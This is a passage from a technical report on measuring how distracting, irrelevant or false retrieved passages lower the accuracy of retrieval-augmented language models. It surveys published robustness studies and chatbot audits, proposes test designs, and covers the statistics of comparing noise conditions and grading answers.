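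- **Retrieval order robustness** is the average of 1 − 2σ, where σ is the standard deviation of correctness across the three orders.

All 11 models scored above 80% on every measure, and GPT-4o and o3-mini scored above 90%. For most models, accuracy rose as passages were added. Cao and colleagues conclude that developers can use retrieval without worrying much about the number or order of passages. They contrast this with earlier studies, which found weak robustness with synthetic noise.

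The contrast is smaller than it looks from the percentages. A question that a model gets wrong both with and without passages counts as "no degradation", so a model that can answer few questions unaided will almost always have a high no-degradation rate. Mistral Large lost the right answer on about 14% of questions when it received passages, and its overall accuracy fell below its no-retrieval baseline. If it could answer 60% of the questions unaided (a figure chosen for illustration), it lost nearly a quarter of those answers. Larger models often had lower no-degradation rates than smaller ones, probably because they had more right answers to lose. Cao and colleagues estimate that keeping every answer a model gets right without retrieval would add about 12 points to the accuracy of both Mistral Large and o3-mini.

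The order measure also needs careful interpretation. When one of three orders gives a different verdict from the other two, σ is 0.47 and the case scores only 6%. A score of 80% therefore means that order changed the verdict in about 21% of cases. These changes largely cancel out, so average accuracy barely depends on order.

Cao and colleagues also tried two prompts meant to reduce the harm. Showing the model the passages along with the answer it gave without them raised robustness but limited the best accuracy it could reach. Asking it to pick out the relevant passages first didn't raise robustness, although that method had worked on synthetic noise. Cao and colleagues suspect that the irrelevant passages a real retriever finds are harder to recognise.

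The corpus was Wikipedia, so the prompts probably contained many distracting passages and few factually wrong ones. The results are therefore reassuring about irrelevant passages but provide little evidence about wrong ones.

*RARE* (Zeng, Cao and colleagues, 2025) compared real search results with altered documents on 6,000 questions about finance, economics and policy. One alteration deleted the answer, and another translated the document into a different language and back. Seven of nine models were more robust to the real results. GPT-4.1, for example, scored 0.58 on real results and 0.44 on altered documents, while Llama 3.1 8B, one of the two exceptions, scored 0.34 and 0.47. The score gives credit for admitting that an answer is unavailable, and none of the altered documents was deliberately false, so this comparison also concerns missing evidence more than wrong evidence.

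### False and misleading text that people wrote

Two studies used text from the web to test noise that contradicts the truth. In *Worse than Zero-shot?*, Zeng, Gupta and colleagues (2025) built the RAGuard dataset from 2,648 claims by US presidential candidates that the fact-checking site PolitiFact had rated. They reduced PolitiFact's six ratings to true and false, then used Google to find up to ten Reddit posts about each claim. GPT-4 judged each claim using one post at a time. They labelled the post supporting if GPT-4's verdict was right and misleading if it was wrong. Posts that didn't help settle the claim were labelled irrelevant.

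The table shows the percentage of correct verdicts on a true-or-false task. Guessing gives about 50%, so these scores can't be compared directly with exact match scores.

| Passages in the prompt | Gemini 1.5 Flash | GPT-4o mini | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.1 | 67.3 | 74.5 | 62.5 | 64.0 |
| Top search result | 56.7 | 64.8 | 70.1 | 59.4 | 59.1 |
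| Top five search results | 57.6 | 65.9 | 68.6 | 61.4 | 58.9 |
| One post linked to the claim, any label | 52.4 | 53.2 | 51.2 | 61.1 | 51.6 |
| One misleading post | 30.6 | 46.0 | 37.1 | 36.8 | 28.2 |

Retrieval lowered accuracy for every model, by 1 to 6 points with ordinary search and by 21 to 37 points with a misleading post. The second range probably overstates the harm. Zeng and colleagues chose the misleading posts because a similar model had failed on them. Also, only 788 claims have such a post, and these may be harder, even without retrieval, than the full set of claims used for the no-retrieval scores.

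The paper doesn't report separate accuracies for supporting and irrelevant posts, but the table allows an estimate of their combined accuracy. Misleading posts make up 11.1% of the collection. If each post counted once in the "any label" row, the models scored 53–55% with supporting and irrelevant posts combined, except Llama 3, which scored 64%. Claude lost 23 points in that row, only about 4 of them from misleading posts. Most of the rest must come from irrelevant posts, which are far more numerous. Some of that loss may be refusals, since any output other than true or false counted as an error.

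A "misleading" post can also be accurate. In one case, a post with accurate job figures for 2024 led models to the wrong verdict on a claim about the 2000s. Planted errors rarely include this kind of date mismatch, which a reader could in principle notice.

The second study, *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence* (Amirshahi, Bigdeli and colleagues, 2025), allows a more direct comparison between natural and manufactured falsehoods. It used web pages that human assessors had labelled for a series of evaluations on health misinformation. Pages labelled helpful agree with the medical consensus on a treatment, and those labelled harmful contradict it. Twenty-two questions were about Covid-19, and 27 were about other treatments, such as zinc supplements in pregnancy. Each prompt contained one page, and another model judged whether the response took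 the correct side.

The same questions were paired with false pages that language models generated. Some were helpful pages with their facts inverted, some were paraphrases of harmful pages, and some were written from scratch to argue for the wrong answer. The table averages the published scores of six models, including GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, for neutrally worded questions.

| Page in the prompt | Other treatments (% correct) | Covid-19 (% correct) |
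|---|---|---|
| None | 75 | 89 |
| Helpful, written by people | 96 | 93 |
| Harmful, written by people | 37 | 67 |
| Harmful page paraphrased by a model | 58 | 77 |
| Helpful page with facts inverted by a model | 33 | 75 |
| False page written from scratch by a model | 2 | 21 |

Pages with inverted facts lowered accuracy about as much as real harmful pages did, slightly more on general treatments and slightly less on Covid-19. Pages written from scratch lowered it far more. GPT-5 answered 43% of the general questions correctly with a real harmful page and under 3% with one written from scratch. This suggests that tests such as NoiserBench, in which a model writes the case for a falsehood, exaggerate the harm from an ordinary false page. Changing the facts in a real document may give a closer estimate. These results come from yes-or-no questions about treatments, and could differ for questions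 about names or dates.

Newer models were not clearly safer. GPT-5 resisted harmful pages best, but its accuracy on general treatments still fell from 82% without a page to 43% with a harmful one. Amirshahi and colleagues suggest that models do better on Covid-19 because developers trained them more heavily against misinformation about it. But the pages for the two groups came from different collections, so differences in the pages may also be responsible. The no-retrieval scores are also imprecise because there were so few questions. GPT-4.1's 89% on general treatments has a 95% interval of 74% to 100%.

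Adding a helpful page to the prompt partly restored accuracy. When users phrased their questions in line with the truth, GPT-4.1 scored 1.7% on general treatments with only a false page written from scratch, 39% when a helpful page came before it, and 45% when the helpful page came after it. With eight helpful passages and two false ones, GPT-4.1 often answered every question correctly. With two helpful passages and eight false ones written from scratch, it scored 4%. The mix of helpful and false passages therefore mattered much more than their order, and the single-page figures apply to a search that returns only a false page.

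### How often search returns each kind

The harm in practice depends on how common each kind of passage is. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Magic Mushroom*, examined the results of BM25, the dense retriever e5 and a hybrid of the two. As the systems retrieved more passages, the share of golden passages fell consistently and the shares of noise rose. But the size and pattern of these changes differed between subjects, such as history and literature, and between retrievers within one subject. No type of noise showed a general trend.

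Zhang and colleagues published these measurements as charts and didn't explain how they sorted the retrieved passages into types. This matters most for erroneous passages, because identifying them requires fact-checking. The labels in Magic Mushroom also differ from the ones in this report. In Magic Mushroom, "distracting noise" means a golden passage with its key fact replaced, which this report calls an erroneous passage. "Inconsequential noise" corresponds to a distracting passage here, and "low-quality noise" mixes badly formatted text with false statements that don't answer the question.

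Four mixtures of ten passages loosely follow the measurements. The passages were manufactured or deliberately selected, and their shares in each mixture are design choices. The last two columns give correctness, graded by GPT-4 from 0 to 100.

| Mixture | Golden | Erroneous | Low quality | Distracting | Random | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% | 10% | 10% | 20% | 46.8 | 36.6 |
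| 2 | 30% | 10% | 20% | 10% | 30% | 75.2 | 63.4 |
| 3 | 20% | 20% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 69.9 | 55.4 |
| 4 | 20% | 40% | 10% | 20% | 10% | 47.5 | 33.6 |

With golden passages fixed at 30%, Llama's accuracy fell 28 points when the share of erroneous passages rose from 10% to 30%. Llama also did much better in mixture 3 than in mixture 1, despite having fewer golden passages. The number of erroneous passages therefore affected accuracy more than the total amount of noise, which was the same or higher in the mixtures where Llama did well. All scores were above the no-retrieval baselines of 36.8 for Llama and 16.3 for Qwen. Under such conditions, a system's accuracy could vary by almost 30 points depending on the share of erroneous passages, which researchers have not measured for real search.

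The closest measurement is of how often search results disagree. *Open Domain Question Answering with Conflicting Contexts* (2024) ran unambiguous questions through Google Search and found conflicting answers in the results for about 25% of them. Conflicts occurred for almost 40% of questions beginning with "how" and about 20% of those beginning with "who". The conflicting results contained 2.47 different answers on average. At least half of the results supported one answer in only 29% of these cases, so a model that picks the majority answer would often not have one to pick.

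The 25% is not an error rate, because two different answers can both be acceptable, for instance when one is more precise, and results that all repeat the same mistake don't conflict. The table lists this figure with the other available frequencies.

| Source | Search | What the researchers counted | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Dense retriever, Wikipedia | Top passages without the answer string | 50% on Natural Questions, 39% on TriviaQA |
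| *Open Domain Question Answering with Conflicting Contexts* | Google | Questions with conflicting answers in the results | About 25% |
| Zeng and colleagues, RAGuard | Google, Reddit only | Irrelevant posts | 72.5% |
| Zeng and colleagues, RAGuard | Google, Reddit only | Posts that led GPT-4 to a wrong verdict | 11.1% |

Irrelevant passages are clearly common, but it is harder to say how often search returns misleading ones. The RAGuard percentages come from a site full of political argument, and the search excluded the fact-checks that an ordinary web search might return. Zeng and colleagues report that the retriever found misleading posts for 44.8% of claims when it returned five posts. That figure is hard to interpret because only 29.8% of claims have a misleading post linked to them. If it covers only those claims, the search found a misleading post for about 13% of the whole set. People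 can also plant false pages and write them to rank highly, so no single frequency would apply to every subject or period.

### Search assistants in use

Audits of public chatbots test current products, but with few questions. In August 2026, the broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, put 30 questions based on false narratives from Russia, China and Iran to six chatbots and four search engines. Huo (2026), in *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, reports that the chatbots mostly debunked the falsehoods and did better than the search engines, but that the AI summaries above search results did worse. One question was why Ukraine had bombed a monastery in Kyiv that Russia had in fact shelled. Every chatbot caught the error, according to Abu-Fadel (2026) in *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*.

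The British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) published less favourable results the same month. Several models repeated false claims about AI-generated images, wars and royal quarrels. Some did so even after Full Fact had published corrections online, though the models may not have retrieved those pages. The two audits used different questions, and well-known state propaganda may be easier to recognise than a new rumour.

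Both audits assess whole products, so they can't separate the effect of a false page from what the model learned in training or from a false premise in the question. *Retrieved but Not Read* (2026) identifies one way search itself can contribute to errors. Its tests used facts that had changed, such as those in drug labels and company filings, and models with search often answered from the snippets on the results page without opening the pages. The answer can then repeat a misleading snippet that the full page would have corrected.

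## How should a test set the type and amount of noise?

A test should add one kind of noise at a time and keep the rest of the prompt the same. Otherwise, a fall in accuracy could have several causes. Researchers looking for a reader model's weaknesses can use far more noise than a search would return, but those estimating how much accuracy a working system loses need the mix of passages its own retriever returns. A factually wrong passage usually lowers accuracy more than a distracting one, but distracting passages may lower it more in total if they turn up often enough.

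### Stress tests and estimates

A stress test with extreme noise can show that false passages mislead a reader model, but the accuracy loss it measures applies only to prompts like those in the test.

Kim and colleagues measured very different losses in two tests on PopQA, using the same reader and the same summariser (the one trained without added noise). In the harsher test, on 413 questions, adding one erroneous passage to a golden one lowered exact match by 10.7 points. The milder test used the ordinary top five search results for the full question set, and altered one golden passage only where the search had found at least two golden passages. Exact match fell by 2.3 points, from 44.1% to 41.8%. Many questions in this test had no altered passage, and others still had several golden ones. Even the 2.3-point drop is not an estimate of the loss in real use, because the researchers chose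 how often to plant an error.

Some descriptions of test sets don't clearly separate typical retrieval from stress tests. Zhang and colleagues present all four of their Magic Mushroom mixtures as typical of real retrieval, but they also describe the one with 40% erroneous passages as a stress test. Treating that mixture only as a stress test is safer.

### The conditions to run

The table shows a design for five-passage prompts. Random passages fill the places that other noise doesn't take, so all five-passage prompts are about the same length.

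| Condition | Golden | Random | Distracting | Erroneous | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No retrieval | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | What the reader knows unaided |
| Golden only | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Accuracy with perfect retrieval |
| Random | 1 | 4 | 0 | 0 | The effect of length and unrelated text |
| Distracting | 1 | 3, 2 or 0 | 1, 2 or 4 | 0 | The effect of on-topic text without the answer |
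| Erroneous | 1 | 3, 2 or 0 | 0 | 1, 2 or 4 | The effect of a false answer |
| Failed search | 0 | 5 in total, one kind at a time | | | What happens when search finds no answer |

Accuracy scores with noise mean little without both baselines. For example, Zhang and colleagues report that a small amount of erroneous text (10% of the passages) reduced one system's accuracy to 40.6%, which they call significant degradation. The system was Llama 3.1 8B with SKR, a method that first checks whether the model needs outside information. The same system scored 41.5% with golden passages alone, so the noise lowered its accuracy by about one point. Its low score came almost entirely from SKR, since Llama scored 84.1% with the same golden passages and without SKR.

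The no-retrieval baseline shows when a system would do better without its passages. Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Oriented Information Retrieval*, tested Llama 2 7B on 500 Natural Questions items. It scored 23.6% without passages and 43.2% with one golden passage. Adding nine noise passages from the same search lowered the score to between 22.2% and 26.6%, depending on the golden passage's position, which is close to the score without passages. With noise passages alone, it scored 8.0%. This drop is a reason to include the failed-search condition, because noise passages may make a model miss questions it can answer without them.

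The paper gives a second score for a single golden passage, 47.0%, from another experiment on the same 500 questions. It doesn't explain the 19-question difference between the two scores. Comparing every noise condition with the same golden-only run avoids this ambiguity.

### Keeping the golden passages fixed

Many tests add noise by replacing search results, which also removes evidence. *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) replaced passages at random. As noise rose from 10% to 30%, the share of questions with golden evidence in the results fell from 71.1% to 56.1%, and average token F1 fell from 0.548 to 0.442. These are relative drops of 21% and 19%, so missing evidence could explain the whole drop in F1.

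A test that replaces a golden passage with noise can hide differences between kinds of noise, because the evidence is gone whichever kind is used. Jain and Vedam replaced one passage, usually a golden one, with a random passage, one similar to the question, or one similar to the passage it replaced. Qwen3 8B scored 35.4% in all three cases, on about 99 questions each.

A test should keep all the golden passages for questions that need several facts. In another of Jain and Vedam's tests, with 51 such questions, removing either of two supporting passages lowered F1 by about 0.2, and removing both lowered it by 0.49. In about one in seven cases, the reader model succeeded without either passage alone but failed when both were missing.

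Magic Mushroom keeps the number of passages at ten and reduces the number of golden ones as noise rises. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B on single-fact questions. The numbers of erroneous passages are averages calculated from the proportions in which Zhang and colleagues drew their noise.

| Noise share | Golden passages | Erroneous passages (average) | Correctness (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
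| 0% | 10 | 0 | 84.1 |
| 30% | 7 | 1.0 | 76.8 |
| 50% | 5 | 1.6 | 73.9 |
| 70% | 3 | 2.3 | 59.9 |
| 90% | 1 | 2.9 | 44.9 |
| 100% | 0 | 3.2 | 18.0 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that performance collapses once noise exceeds 50%. But golden passages outnumber erroneous ones three to one at that point, and at 90% noise the ratio is reversed, so the steep fall may depend on the balance between true and false answers rather than on the share of noise. The ten golden passages are rewrites of one document, and real searches seldom return ten passages with the right answer. With one golden passage in the prompt, the steep fall would probably start at a much lower share of noise.

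### Length, position and the noise curve

The random condition in the design above is a better comparison for distracting and erroneous passages than the golden-only baseline, because random passages control for length. The golden-only baseline is still necessary because random passages can lower accuracy too.

The golden passage should appear in the same position in every condition, or in each position equally often. In the experiment by Dai and colleagues, position changed accuracy by about 4 points and noise changed it by about 20, but in other tests position had a much larger effect. The instruction and output limit should also stay the same, and the limit should allow a full sentence, because truncated answers helped make random passages look useful in the "Power of Noise" experiments.

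Accuracy may not change linearly with noise, so a test should include several noise levels. The report should define its noise ratio, because researchers use the term for both the share of noise in the final prompt and the amount of noise added to the original results. In the design above, every prompt with a golden passage and four others is 80% noise, because random passages count as noise. The horizontal axis should therefore show the share of distracting or erroneous passages, here 0%, 20%, 40% and 80%. The report should also state whether the erroneous passages repeat one false answer or give different ones.

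### Splitting questions by what the reader knows

Noise can make a reader lose an answer it knew, or stop it from finding one it didn't know. Average accuracy combines the two. Zhang and colleagues separate them with three measures, each a share of all questions:

- **Hallucination rate** (*H*) is the accuracy lost on questions the reader got right without retrieval and gets wrong with it.
- **Confusion rate** (*C*) is the share of questions the reader got right without retrieval but declines to answer with it.
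- **Rectification rate** (*R*) is the accuracy gained on questions the reader got wrong without retrieval.

These should add up to the overall change, so that

$$\text{accuracy with retrieval} = \text{accuracy without retrieval} - H - C + R.$$

The published figures fit this equation to within rounding. Llama 3.1 8B scored 36.8% without retrieval. With only golden passages, *H* was 2.4, *C* was 0.2 and *R* was 49.9, which gives 84.1%. At 90% noise, the values were 12.8, 0.4 and 21.4, which gives 45.0%, against a reported 44.9%. Of the 39 points lost, about 28 came from questions that retrieval no longer helped with and fewer than 11 from questions the model could answer without retrieval. A test limited to questions the model can answer without retrieval would have missed most of the drop in accuracy.

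The two groups also need different standards. In RARE, Zeng and colleagues expect a robust reader to answer correctly whatever the passages contain if it already knows the answer. If it doesn't, it should use a correct passage when there is one and otherwise say that the information is missing.

Asking each question once is a poor way to identify what a reader knows, because some correct answers are lucky guesses. A few of those will turn wrong on a second attempt even without noise, and the noise will then appear to have caused the errors. Asking several times and counting only consistent answers reduces this problem. Luo and colleagues did something similar when they required 80% accuracy per question.

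### From the loss per question to the loss in use

The effect of each kind of noise on a working system depends on how much damage it does and how often it occurs. In its simplest form,

$$\text{expected loss} = \text{share of questions affected} \times \text{loss on those questions}.$$

In the PopQA stress test, Kim and colleagues' reader lost 5.8 points to a distracting passage and 10.7 to an erroneous one. If a retriever returned a distracting passage for 70% of questions and an erroneous one for 5%, the expected losses would be 0.70 × 5.8 = 4.1 points and 0.05 × 10.7 = 0.5 points. Distracting passages would then lead to about eight times as many lost correct answers, even though each one does less harm. These shares are invented, since researchers have not measured how often ordinary search returns erroneous passages.

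| Questions with a distracting passage | Questions with an erroneous passage | Expected loss, distracting | Expected loss, erroneous |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 5% | 4.1 | 0.5 |
| 70% | 20% | 4.1 | 2.1 |
| 70% | 38% | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| 40% | 30% | 2.3 | 3.2 |

Distracting passages reduce overall accuracy more than erroneous ones do if they affect more than about 1.8 times as many questions. This threshold is the ratio of the loss from erroneous passages to the loss from distracting ones, 10.7 / 5.8.

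That ratio depends on which stress test the losses come from. It is about 2.1 for ACoRN's Natural Questions and TriviaQA sets, 1.4 for the RAG-Bench averages, and 34 for Llama 3 8B on NoiserBench, where a distracting passage lowered accuracy by 1.2 points and false ones lowered it by 41.0. With the NoiserBench losses and the same invented shares, false passages would lower accuracy by about 2 points and distracting ones by 0.8, so the choice of test can reverse the conclusion.

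The calculation also assumes that the losses from the two kinds of passage can be added together when a prompt contains both. It applies the loss measured on 413 questions, all with at least two golden passages in the original search results, to questions where search did worse. Real prompts usually contain several distracting passages, but the test added one.

To replace the invented shares, developers can take a random sample of their users' questions, run their own retriever and label the passages. Finding erroneous passages requires fact-checking, so the sample will probably be small. If 15 of 300 questions have an erroneous passage, the estimate is 5%, with a margin of error from about 3% to 8%. The expected loss from erroneous passages would then be 0.3 to 0.9 points. This estimate is imprecise, but it is enough to show that distracting passages would lower accuracy more than erroneous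 ones if they affect 70% of questions and the PopQA losses apply.

### Is the difference larger than chance?

A test set is a sample of the questions people could ask, so every score has a sampling error. If a reader answers a share *p* of *n* questions correctly, the standard error is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

With 3,000 questions and 50% accuracy, the standard error is 0.9 points. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) uses the same formula for a benchmark with 164 questions and gets 4 points. For two scores from separate sets of 3,000 questions, the standard error of the difference is √2 times larger, or 1.3 points, so a gap has to exceed about 2.5 points to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

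A noise test can detect smaller gaps in accuracy because it uses the same questions in every condition. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends analysing the difference on each question instead of comparing the two totals. For answers that are simply right or wrong, the standard method is McNemar's test, which uses only the questions whose result changed. It compares *b*, the number of questions the reader got right without noise and wrong with it, with *c*, the number it got wrong without noise and right with it.

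If noise had no effect, each change would be equally likely to go in either direction, like a coin toss. The exact version of the test, which *MameLoshnLM* (2026) applies to a Yiddish language model, calculates how often *b* + *c* tosses would give a split at least as uneven as the observed one. For larger numbers of changes, an approximation is enough. *Explaining News Bias Detection* (2025) gives it as

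$$\chi^2 = \frac{(|b-c|-1)^2}{b+c}.$$

A value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level.

Suppose that noise turns 180 of 3,000 answers from right to wrong and 135 from wrong to right. Accuracy falls by 45 questions, or 1.5 points, which is too little to detect by comparing two separate samples. McNemar's test on the paired answers gives 44² / 315 = 6.1, a p-value of about 0.01, so the fall is probably real.

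The test needs *b* and *c*, which papers seldom publish. In the PopQA stress test, the reader answered 242 of 413 questions correctly with a distracting passage and 222 with an erroneous one. That difference of 20 is significant if fewer than about 94 answers changed between the two conditions, but Kim and colleagues report only the totals. Publishing the result for each question would let anyone run the test.

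Researchers can also work out in advance how many questions a test needs. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) explains that the chance of detecting a difference depends on its size, the size of the test set and how often the two conditions give the same result. If noise changes the result on 10% of questions, a test needs roughly 2,000 questions for an 80% chance of detecting a 2-point loss in accuracy, and nearly 8,000 for a 1-point loss.

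Models that choose their words partly at random add another source of error. According to *evalci* (2026), a paper on a Python library for such statistics, two runs of one model can differ by more than the published gap between two models. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* found that this variation between runs was typically larger than the error from the choice of questions. Averaging several runs per question reduces the variation. But three runs on 1,000 questions give less information than one run on 3,000 questions, because answers to the same question tend to agree. Standard errors that account for this grouping can be more than three times as large as those that treat every answer as independent.

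McNemar's test doesn't work for F1 or averaged scores. Jain and Vedam instead used the paired bootstrap, drawing thousands of random samples from their questions, with repeats allowed, and recalculating the average difference each time. When they duplicated a passage for GPT-5.2, accuracy fell by 2 points on 100 questions, but the 95% interval ran from a 7-point loss to a 3-point gain, so the fall could easily be due to chance.

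Testing many conditions also makes false positives more likely. Three kinds of noise at five levels give 15 comparisons. If these were independent, the chance of at least one looking significant would be better than even, even if noise had no effect. Choosing the main comparison before running the test avoids this.

### What exact match hides

Exact match gives 0 to a refusal, a truncated answer and a confident falsehood. The difference between these can be large when every passage is noise. The table gives results from Magic Mushroom, where GPT-4 scored the answers and could give partial credit, so the last column is approximate.

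| Reader, all ten passages noise | Correct (%) | Refused (%) | Neither (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18.0 | 5.9 | 76 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 17.9 | 48.6 | 34 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 7.4 | 45.2 | 47 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 28.9 | 16.8 | 54 |

Llama 3.1 8B and DeepSeek-R1 have almost the same accuracy, but DeepSeek-R1 gives fewer than half as many wrong answers. For a medical or legal service, giving fewer wrong answers would probably matter more than a few points of accuracy.

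A test should therefore report refusals separately, though automatic counts can miss some. In *FATHOMS-RAG* (2025), a hand check of 48 answers found that the detection program had missed two refusals worded like "the provided excerpt does not contain". Telling the reader model to use a fixed phrase makes refusals easier to count but, like the NO-RES option, can cause needless ones. Running the test with and without a refusal option shows how much the option affects the results.

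Exact match also gives 0 to correct answers that are worded differently from the reference. Ho, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Reassessing Extractive QA Datasets at Scale*, graded 1,288 answers from eight models by hand. The correlation with these human grades was 0.22 for exact match, 0.40 for F1 and 0.85 for the best judge model, a language model that compares each answer with the reference. For Llama 3.1 70B, they couldn't calculate a correlation for exact match because none of its answers in the sample matched a reference exactly.

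Those correlations probably understate how well exact match works in most noise tests. The prompt asked models to reason before answering, and many answers contained extra words. Mixtral 8x7B scored 7.1% by exact match on HotpotQA and 89.0% according to one judge. Exact match works better with prompts that ask for only a name or date.

Exact match may also be adequate for comparing systems even when it is unreliable for single answers. On questions whose answers were mostly names, *CUS-QA* (2025) found correlations above 0.85 between systems' average human grades and their scores on simple measures of text overlap. Those measures give partial credit, so the result doesn't apply directly to exact match. Exact match can still rank the kinds of noise correctly if it rejects the same share of correct answers in every condition.

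### Judge models and their errors

Judge models recognise paraphrases but make other mistakes. In *ReCoQA* (2026), a test set about real estate, the judge rejected correct lists whose items were in a different order and accepted answers that listed items when the question asked how many there were. Its total scores were within 0.3 points of exact match for all four models, and the researchers kept exact match as their main score. Ho and colleagues' judges did well on numbers but less well on job titles.

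A high rate of agreement with human graders can also be misleading. If 80% of a reader's answers are right, a judge that accepts every answer will agree with humans 80% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If *p_o* is the observed agreement and *p_e* the agreement expected by chance,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

The judge in this example has a kappa of 0. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) recommends reporting kappa with any agreement figure. It states that 80–85% agreement on MT-Bench, a set of comparisons between chatbot answers, corresponds to a kappa of about 0.48, but its own assumption that chance agreement is one third would give 0.70 to 0.78. The recommendation still makes sense, but the size of the correction for chance is uncertain.

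Some tests with erroneous passages count the false answer as correct, which can make automatic grading less accurate. *Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) replaced correct reference answers with wrong ones and tested whether 13 judges would grade by the new reference. On PopQA, where the new reference was a random answer of the same type, GPT-4o's grading accuracy fell from 98.0% to 70.9%. On SciQ, a set of science questions, it fell from 98.5% to 49.8%. GPT-5 lost less than 3 points on both. Errors were most common when the judge had to accept an answer that matched the false reference.

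This matters less for an ordinary noise test, where the reference is true. Most judges graded more than 90% of answers correctly against true references, including false answers that they had to reject. But measuring how often a reader adopted the planted falsehood requires a judge that will match answers to a false reference. Searching the answers for the planted name is safer, as long as someone checks those that also mention the true name.

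Other scores try to trace each error to a passage. *RAGChecker* (2024) splits a response into claims and checks which passages support each one. Its "relevant noise sensitivity" is the share of claims that are wrong and supported by a relevant passage, and its "irrelevant noise sensitivity" is the same share for irrelevant passages. Unlike exact match, these scores can show that a wrong answer came from the search results. However, they sort passages by relevance, not truth, so they may not distinguish errors that come from distracting passages from errors that come from factually wrong ones.

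There is less evidence that these scores match human judgement. *ragR* (2026) compared four automatic RAG scores with the judgements of two human graders and found agreement of 80.0% to 98.7%. The four scores covered the quality of the search results, whether the answer followed from them and whether it addressed the question, but not noise sensitivity.

Automated judges also need checking at each level of noise, because noise may change the kind of answer they have to grade. Zhang and colleagues checked 200 answers per level and found that GPT-4 and humans gave very similar average scores. Averages can match even when individual grades differ, because a judge's mistakes in one direction can cancel those in the other. While grading the same 200 answers by hand, researchers could also sort the failures into refusals, truncated answers, copies of the planted falsehood and other errors.
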